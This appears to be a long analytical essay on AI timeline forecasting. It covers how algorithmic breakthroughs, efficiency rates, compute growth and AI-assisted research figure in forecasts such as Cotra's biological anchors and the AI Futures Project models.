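An invention whose gain grows with compute may look unimpressive when researchers first try it. Suppose a new method's gain is 1.5× at 10¹⁸ FLOP and grows as compute to the power 0.3. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain would be about 95×. A researcher who tested only at 10¹⁸ FLOP might choose a rival method that gives 2× at every scale. They might also dismiss the 1.5× as an effect of tuning, since Hernandez and Brown found that smoothing one training schedule could change a design's efficiency by 2–4×.

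Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, offered an explanation in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Each algorithm has a range of compute over which adding more helps, and beyond that range the returns fall steeply. Old and new algorithms perform similarly within the old one's range, so the new one's main advantage is that it can keep improving beyond that range. On this view, early tests use amounts of compute at which the two algorithms differ least.

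Three of the inventions or their close relatives behaved this way:

- When Google's researchers tested FLAN at several sizes, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. It helped only the larger ones.
- Chain-of-thought prompting brought little or no benefit until models reached roughly 100 billion parameters, according to the Google paper that introduced it in 2022.
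- Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 couldn't learn from its own reasoning even in simple arithmetic, because it got too few answers right to begin with.

A team that tried self-taught reasoning when GPT-2 came out in 2019 could therefore have concluded that it didn't work. Forethought makes a similar point about reasoning training, which requires a model to succeed often enough to have something to reward. The threshold varies, though. InstructGPT's training worked at 1.3 billion parameters, perhaps because its data came from real requests and contractors' demonstrations.

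Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering training data helps at small scale but does harm with enough compute. A forecaster who counted every promising small-scale result would overestimate progress in such cases.

However, large gains become hard to miss as compute grows. A new method has to beat an old one that researchers have spent years tuning, and a bigger advantage makes up for more mistakes. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. A well-built transformer might then be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, so anyone who tried it would notice. More teams can also afford large experiments each year, so Forethought thinks nobody could have prevented the discovery for very long.

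If this is right, the date of an invention depends partly on when training runs become large enough to reveal it. Forecasters can project the size of training runs fairly well, so they might be able to predict when a known but disappointing method would start to work well. They still couldn't do this for a method that nobody had tried.

The transformer is only a partial example of a hidden gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of 7.9× over the LSTM even in their very small models, which is more than tuning would normally explain. Researchers quickly recognised the transformer as a better way to translate, but in 2017 they couldn't see how much its advantage would grow, or that the same design would come to dominate almost every other language task. Others followed o1 quickly, but that is weaker evidence that the discovery was inevitable. DeepSeek published its own method about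 four months after o1-preview, when OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked.

### Cotra's efficiency rate

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given task every two to three years, a gain of about 1.3× a year. Later estimates are closer to 3×. Over ten years, 1.3× a year compounds to a 14-fold gain and 3× to about 59,000-fold, so a forecast based on Cotra's assumption would underestimate the gain by a factor of more than 4,000.

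*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes the passage in which Cotra explained her choice of halving time. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image classifiers. A colleague's reading of Grace's survey suggested 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened the halving time, partly because researchers had worked directly on the narrow tasks in those studies, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. She also thought it might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, and that some readers might reasonably shorten the halving time instead.

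Without the adjustment, a 16-month halving time would have given growth of about 1.7× a year. On a log scale, that closes only about 30% of the gap between 1.3× and 3×. The rest of the error came from using image classifiers with an easy target as a guide to frontier language models.

A comparison of chess programs in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay shows that the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the standard of play chosen as the target. A program using modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than 1,000 times, which makes hardware look much more important. But old algorithms couldn't reach the 2015 standard of play on any realistic amount of hardware, so software looks much more important for that target.

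According to Scott Alexander's post-mortem, the largest error in Cotra's forecast was its rate of algorithmic efficiency growth. Alexander cites a review by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data to check Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it. Both models had effective compute growing 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×. On a log scale, the error in the efficiency rate accounts for about three-quarters of that gap. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

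Cotra's forecast seems to have used too low a rate rather than missed a breakthrough. The transformer was already three years old when she wrote the report, and most of the progress behind Ho and colleagues' figure of about 3× a year, which covers 2012 to 2023, had happened by then. A forecaster could therefore have chosen a higher rate without foreseeing a new invention. Cotra also considered breakthroughs separately, as the chance that some advance would make an impossibly large training run feasible.

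The distinction is less clear if the transformer's advantage grows with compute. In that case, part of the faster rate after 2020 came from an existing invention whose full value had not yet appeared, and small image classifiers were poorly suited to measuring it. The later estimates may also be too high. The low end of Ho and colleagues' wider range is 1.5× a year, not far above Cotra's figure.

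Critics noticed early on that the rate was a single guess. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that she gave no ranges for her efficiency, hardware and spending assumptions, so the final forecast left out much of the uncertainty. The criticism was good, but its author expected the errors to make the forecast too early. He thought hardware would improve more slowly than Cotra had assumed and suggested similar caution about algorithms. A commenter replied that a wider range should also raise the probability of transformative AI before 2030. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety group Apollo Research, correctly argued that the model was overconfident and that algorithms would probably improve faster than it assumed.

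### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky thought the problem went deeper than the choice of rate. His essay takes the form of an imaginary conversation with Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer, and its central argument has three steps:

1. The compute needed to build human-level AI depends on how much researchers know about building it.
2. Forecasters can plot the growth of computing power, but nobody has a usable graph of that knowledge.
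3. Developers look for the cheapest method available. They won't carry out the training run in the forecast with slightly better algorithms, because they will have found a different method that uses compute in another way.

Yudkowsky tested the halving time against past systems. If compute requirements halve every two to three years, developers should have been able to match GPT-2, released in 2019, using pre-transformer methods and only about twice the compute, and to match AlphaGo using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the compute. He found both implausible.

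He was probably right about GPT-2, since Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer had an advantage of about 77× over the LSTM at the scale of 2017. Hernandez and Brown's guess that an earlier game-playing method would have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute supports his claim about AlphaGo. But an average rate can be correct even if some tasks improve much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said in the comments that ordinary progress was probably slower than Cotra's average, with occasional, much faster breakthroughs, which made the total hard to predict.

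Cotra replied that Yudkowsky's test didn't use her definition. She had imagined giving a strong team of researchers a very large budget and two to five years to solve a task, and asked how much they would have to spend on compute. Such a team can invent new methods along the way, so one that started in 2015 might have found something like the transformer before training its final model. Cotra thought a good team could have matched GPT-2 a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more.

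Her definition answers the objection by allowing for some inventions, but nobody can run the experiment it describes, so it's very hard to show that any particular halving time is wrong. Comparing old and new methods at least produces a number.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the forecast as a kind of upper bound. He pointed out that the report estimated when one very expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, without assuming that developers would use today's methods. An unknown breakthrough could only bring the date forward, by giving developers a cheaper route. He also doubted that a new paradigm would take over by 2040. Deep learning had been the main source of advances for nearly a decade, and earlier changes of paradigm may have been frequent because the field was making less progress.

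The bound holds only if the expensive route works. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that a model with GPT-3's exact design would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. He wrote this before GPT-4 existed, so the threshold was vague. The evidence since then is mostly against him. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Epoch Capabilities Index in early 2025. But by then developers had changed much more than model size, and nobody has tried GPT-3's exact design at the scale Cotra imagined.

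People still disagree about whether reasoning training was the kind of surprise Yudkowsky meant. Alexander thinks it was too small to count, and that Cotra's expectation of smooth, measurable progress has mostly proved correct. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that it was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky described, because it let developers improve models by using more compute for each answer, which Cotra's model did not include. A commenter estimated that it gave about two years of nearly free progress, but doubted that it mattered in the long run, since longer answers soon cost more than hiring people.

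Cotra's forecast was thrown off more by the wrong rate of efficiency progress than by missing reasoning training. From 2020 to 2024, the difference between 1.3× and 3× a year compounds to a factor of about 28. Reasoning training gave an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on the tests where it helped most consistently. If Cotra had foreseen it but kept the same efficiency rate, the forecast would still have been much too late.

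Yudkowsky claimed that nobody could learn much about dates from Cotra's method. He also claimed that her dates were too late, and people often confuse the two claims. The second has held up well. Alexander takes Crox's corrected date of 2030 as evidence against the first, since the method gives a plausible answer with better inputs. Yudkowsky had already responded to this kind of argument in the essay, where he wrote that somebody would later say everything had happened on trend, but nobody could know in advance which trend they would pick. Hernandez and Brown's trend and Ho and colleagues' trend are both real measurements, but in 2020 Cotra had only Hernandez and Brown's, which is slower.

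### Forecasts for mathematics tests

Forecasts for single tests are easier to check. In 2021 the best model scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. That August the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in June 2022, and they expected 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, far outside their predicted range (Steinhardt, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, 2022). They had not expected a score of 52% until 2025.

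The record came from Minerva, Google's PaLM model with further training on scientific text. Its scores show where the forecast went wrong:

| Model | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| Forecast for June 2022 | 12.7% |
| PaLM, before the extra training | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one answer per problem | 33.6% |
| Minerva, most common of many answers | 50.3% |

The forecasters missed a large gain from better data and another from a simple way to combine answers, neither of which usually appears on lists of breakthroughs. Underestimating growth in model size doesn't explain their error, because PaLM was one of the largest models in the world and still scored below the forecast.

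Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress towards a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, the lead researcher on the 2017 human-feedback paper, gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute later that year, AI experts gave it 8.6% and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

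Much of the error here came from missing an invention, reasoning training, which both winning language models used. It may not have been essential, since a different DeepMind system finished one point short of gold in 2024 by using reinforcement learning to write proofs that a computer could check. However, that system took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. The result favours Yudkowsky over the other forecaster by a factor of about two, which isn't much for a single event.

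Erdil thinks errors like these are typical of tasks that AI can barely do. Extrapolation works fairly well once models have basic competence, but before that there is hardly any trend to extend. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. In a 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had expected computers to do well only where a programmer could write out the rules, and deep learning soon made that assumption obsolete. An accurate efficiency rate wouldn't have corrected the table or the paper, because it measures how fast the compute needed for a known result falls, not which new results will become possible.

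## How do forecasting models treat breakthroughs, and how much does it matter?

Most forecasting models treat breakthroughs as part of a smooth rate of progress. A single invention that unexpectedly raised efficiency tenfold would bring a typical forecast forward by only about a year. Two other assumptions can matter more: whether efficiency gains depend on growth in compute, and whether AI can speed up AI research enough for progress to sustain itself.

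### One smooth rate

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, maintains one of the most detailed models. The August 2026 version, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), can express capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, and software research adds further points every year without extra training compute. The pace of this research depends on human labour, computing power and help from AI. The update lists no separate allowance for breakthroughs.

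The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A simplified version of the model takes the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2× in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20× at the milestone. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone at around May 2028.

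Converting a breakthrough into ECI points shows how much it would shift such a forecast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points, so a tenfold gain would add about 15. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts current progress at 15 points a year. If an extra tenfold breakthrough happened tomorrow, the forecast's dates would therefore be about a year too late.

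If breakthroughs stopped, the slowdown would depend on how much of the current pace came from earlier ones. Epoch AI found that the index rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024. If reasoning training explains the whole increase in pace since then, and now yields no further gains, a 30-point improvement would take about 3.6 years instead of two unless something replaced it. If an equally good invention restored the current pace after two years, the delay would be about 11 months.

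The model also includes the time developers need to retrain their systems with new methods, so a discovery has its full effect only after another training run. This delay makes very fast progress less likely.

A slowdown in compute could have a larger effect than a missing breakthrough. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in both training compute and human labour to slow, which would slow progress before counting any help from AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes a stronger assumption, that progress in algorithms depends on experimental compute and not on the number of researchers. Its long-run result is:

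growth rate of efficiency = (λ / β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of efficiency.

The following calculation shows why the link matters. Suppose training compute has grown 5× a year and efficiency 3×, and the growth rate of compute then halves on a log scale, to 2.2× a year. Effective compute after five years would be:

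| Assumption about efficiency | Compute still grows 5× a year | Compute growth slows to 2.2× |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3× a year | 760,000× | 13,600× |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 760,000× | 870× |

The two forecasts are identical until compute growth slows, and then they differ by a factor of 16. In this example, the choice between them changes the result more than a tenfold breakthrough would.

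*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people a month is then forecast to arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continues. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. In the supporting experiment, time horizons rose with training compute at similar rates in two families of models, but the experiment didn't test whether experimental compute drives the discovery of better algorithms. The rule also assumes that AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of compute.

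### A separate category

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* separates algorithmic efficiency from "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as RLHF, chain of thought, tools and longer inputs. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half a power of ten a year, or roughly 3×. He considered unhobbling, his third source of progress, the hardest to quantify. He expected that between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, effective compute would grow by three to six powers of ten and unhobbling would turn chatbots into agents that could work like remote colleagues.

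In this kind of forecast, a breakthrough can come late without making the effective-compute estimate wrong. Models would keep improving at their underlying task, but people would get less use out of them. If the breakthrough came early, usefulness would jump with no matching rise in effective compute. Because unhobbling often needs little compute, it could continue even if hardware spending slowed. But a category with no yearly rate is hard to test, because almost any pattern of advances would fit unless the forecaster also says which ones to expect and by when.

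Dario Amodei classifies innovations differently. He says an innovation "shifts the curve" if it makes the existing kind of training cheaper. He argues that companies then usually spend more on training, because the improvement lets them afford a smarter model.

Amodei's "paradigm shift" changes what developers are scaling up, as reasoning training did in 2024. His other category, the curve shift, can also include breakthroughs, since a curve shift is occasionally as large as 10×. A paradigm shift differs because it adds a second budget that starts very small.

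The budget for a new training stage, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, can grow much faster than the industry's total training compute. Total training compute usually grows 5× a year, so a thousandfold increase takes more than four years. A company that already spends billions can raise spending on a new stage from $1 million to $1 billion much sooner. For this reason, Amodei called early 2025 a "crossover point".

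An early paradigm shift would therefore cause a burst of progress, followed by slower gains once the new stage takes up much of the budget. A late shift would delay the burst, and ordinary curve shifts would continue in the meantime. Slower growth in total compute would have little effect on the start of the burst, since companies could still reallocate the compute they have, but it would limit how far they could scale the new method. Without another shift, progress would depend on the old stages and on how much more companies could spend on them.

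### Efficiency that needs compute

Both of these treatments assume that a better algorithm is useful as soon as somebody finds it. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the opposite extreme. The usual formula multiplies algorithmic quality, A, by training compute, T, to get capability. The appendix replaces it with:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. Beyond that point, they have no effect until developers get more compute.

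Suppose T is 100 and A is 10, in arbitrary units. Capability is then 10 × 100, or 1,000. A tenfold breakthrough raises A to 100 and capability to 10,000. A second tenfold breakthrough raises A to 1,000 but leaves capability at 10,000, because compute is now the limit. If T later grows tenfold to 1,000, capability grows a hundredfold to 1,000,000.

Under this formula, an early breakthrough can go unnoticed for years. If a breakthrough comes late, A is the limit, and each tenfold increase in compute raises capability only tenfold. If compute stops growing, capability can never exceed T², however many breakthroughs follow. Even if automated research suddenly produced much better algorithms, raising capability past that limit would require more hardware.

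The appendix offers the formula as an illustration and doesn't fit it to data. The formula is based on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest efficiency gains grew with scale, but that finding doesn't show that gains would stop altogether if compute stopped growing. The appendix also gives a reason to doubt that they would. Researchers without much compute would have little incentive to look for methods that work only in huge training runs, and couldn't test them anyway. They might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

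### Two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates capability from efficiency, which the other approaches combine. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Standard growth models treat research effort as one total, which implies that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

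The paper examines whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. This could happen only if AI both needs less compute to run and can do more tasks. If AI needs less compute but still can't do some essential tasks, the humans doing those tasks limit progress. If it can do more tasks without needing less compute for each, the same compute has to cover more work.

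For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return. The efficiency return is:

growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

These logarithmic rates correspond to about 2.5× and 2.4× a year. A return above 1 means each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency, which is enough to support the next doubling.

The capability return is based on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that humans still have to do, and attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software. Together, these figures give a return of 3.45. The estimate is fragile because the 60% comes from a curve fitted to only 15 tasks longer than four hours.

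Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the range of published estimates. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how the input ranges were chosen. The efficiency rate was by far the most important input. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, against 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

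The central rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. Dividing each by Tadepalli's 0.86 gives its own efficiency return:

| Estimate of efficiency progress | Yearly gain | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models, after hardware gains | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Pretraining (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7× | 1.15 |
| Image classifiers (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2.5× | 1.07 |
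| Gains that are equal at every scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.1× | 0.10 |

The first estimate gets half the weight because the model concerns the cost of running AI researchers, while the other three measure training.

The last row excludes the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and its return is far below 1. So whether this model predicts an explosion can depend on whether it includes a few large innovations. If breakthroughs supplied some of the central rate of 2.5× a year and no more came, efficiency growth would only have to fall to just under 2.4× a year to bring the return below 1.

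If returns are above 1, an early breakthrough that only raises the level of technology would bring the acceleration forward. If returns are below 1, it would give a temporary benefit, and growth would keep slowing afterwards. A late breakthrough would delay these effects. The model can't fully capture the effects of slower compute growth, because Tadepalli already holds the compute that runs AI researchers fixed and leaves out training and experimental compute. A shortage of either could stop an acceleration that the model allows.

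### Do gains from different years multiply?

Any forecast based on effective compute assumes that this year's efficiency gain multiplies last year's. Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the gain doesn't compound this way. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, its total fruit output hasn't grown 1,000-fold. Similarly, a data set that helps small models may be useless for larger ones, and training examples aimed at one benchmark may do nothing for the abilities that matter three years later.

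Another commenter accepted the principle but doubted that it matters much in practice, because the transformer still beats the LSTM and the Chinchilla correction still helps. The commenter also cited comparisons in Ho and colleagues' paper as proof that gains can compound for at least three years. Two of those comparisons imply gains of about 4× a year.

Nesov replied that such comparisons often show only that a newer, smaller model can match an older one on an older test. An old innovation counts in a forecast of the best systems only if those systems still use it and it still improves what people now want from them. As a fairer test, he cited a comparison of an original-style transformer with an improved version on the same text. Six years of changes improved efficiency about 5×, or 1.3× a year. The comparison left out mixture-of-experts models, so it understates the total gain.

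The disagreement could greatly change a long forecast. At 3× a year, efficiency would grow about 59,000-fold in ten years, but only a few hundredfold if half of each year's logarithmic gain stopped helping after a year or two. The largest inventions seem fairly unlikely to stop helping, since developers still use them. Better data is more likely to, and Patel and Han found that it contributed more than better methods did in small models.

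### A new paradigm or more of the same?

Some researchers expect the next paradigm to matter more than any further progress from current methods. Steven Byrnes, for example, expects that language models will fall short of human-level AI and that a more brain-like approach will replace them. In 2025 he suggested that once such an approach produced impressive results, reaching superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less. If so, the trend in effective compute would give almost no warning, because the crucial method would barely affect it until shortly before superintelligence.

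Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that an "age of scaling" was giving way to a new age of research. He argued that AI models generalise much worse than people do, and that making them larger wouldn't fix this. He expected it to take about 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a human.

Others think present methods are enough. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. His argument relied on continued scaling and ordinary efficiency gains, not on another paradigm shift. Genewein and colleagues take a middle position. They describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, including scaling and paradigm shifts, and say these routes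 could operate at the same time.

Progress in 2026 supports the second group on at least one point. Systems developed from current methods have made major mathematical discoveries, including the result on the forced Navier–Stokes equations that Genewein and colleagues cite. These discoveries are hard to reconcile with the view that such systems can only recombine what people already know. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes and Sutskever, who doubt that models learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations.

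The two groups also disagree about whether effective compute can represent a new paradigm. Suppose a future method let a model keep learning throughout its life, and no present-day language model could match it at any size. The method would be equivalent to infinite compute in the old paradigm. A forecaster couldn't include that in a yearly average, because even a 1% chance of an infinite gain would make the expected gain infinite.

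A defender of the trend could reply that the old method only has to match the new one eventually, not with today's compute. If it needed a billion times more effective compute, growth of 15× a year would close the gap in less than eight years. With the slower growth in the earlier example, where compute and efficiency slow together, it would take about 15 years. A forecast can therefore include an enormous finite gain, but it has to treat an infinite one as a separate event with its own probability and date.

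Even without a new paradigm, the effects of AI progress could be very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware and more efficient models would cut the compute cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year, even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The estimate assumes that ordinary efficiency gains continue, and it doesn't show that AI would learn to do anything new.

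### Would AI researchers make breakthroughs more regular?

AI is already speeding up AI research more than the AI Futures Project expected. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3× to 3×. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which the update converts into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7×. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

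The forecasters responded by moving their dates earlier. All of them now think that an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. When the forecasters kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7× speed-up, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

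The forecasters made this revision because they had misjudged how strongly AI feeds back into research, not because of any particular invention. Lifland and colleagues were still unsure what had caused the error. This suggests that an error in how a smooth model handles feedback can shift a forecast by more than the one year that a tenfold breakthrough would shift it.

If breakthroughs sped up along with everything else, the total gain would be harder to predict. In the earlier illustration with tenfold steps, about five breakthroughs would normally arrive in ten years, and about eight would arrive at 1.7 times the pace. The average rate would be somewhat steadier, but the typical ten-year error would rise from 150× to about 700× because each additional step adds uncertainty.

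*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI will help most where researchers can check results with little compute, such as making an existing model run faster. It will probably help less with new architectures, whose value may only appear in large training runs. The paper shows how this uneven help could produce a "growth spurt" that soon fades. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, because the other part still uses as much compute as before. Even if the first part needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double.

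In one experiment that fits this pattern, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding more. Small gains might therefore come faster and more regularly while breakthroughs remain rare.

Evidence about higher-level research skill is more favourable to AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which a model released in April 2026 beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary tests in which another model matched experts' research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. The recent mathematical results show that AI can find major new ideas when a computer can verify them. A new way to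 train AI is harder to verify, since researchers may need an expensive run to learn whether it works at full scale. More compute for experiments would help, so the timing of breakthroughs could still depend on hardware even if AI researchers were abundant.
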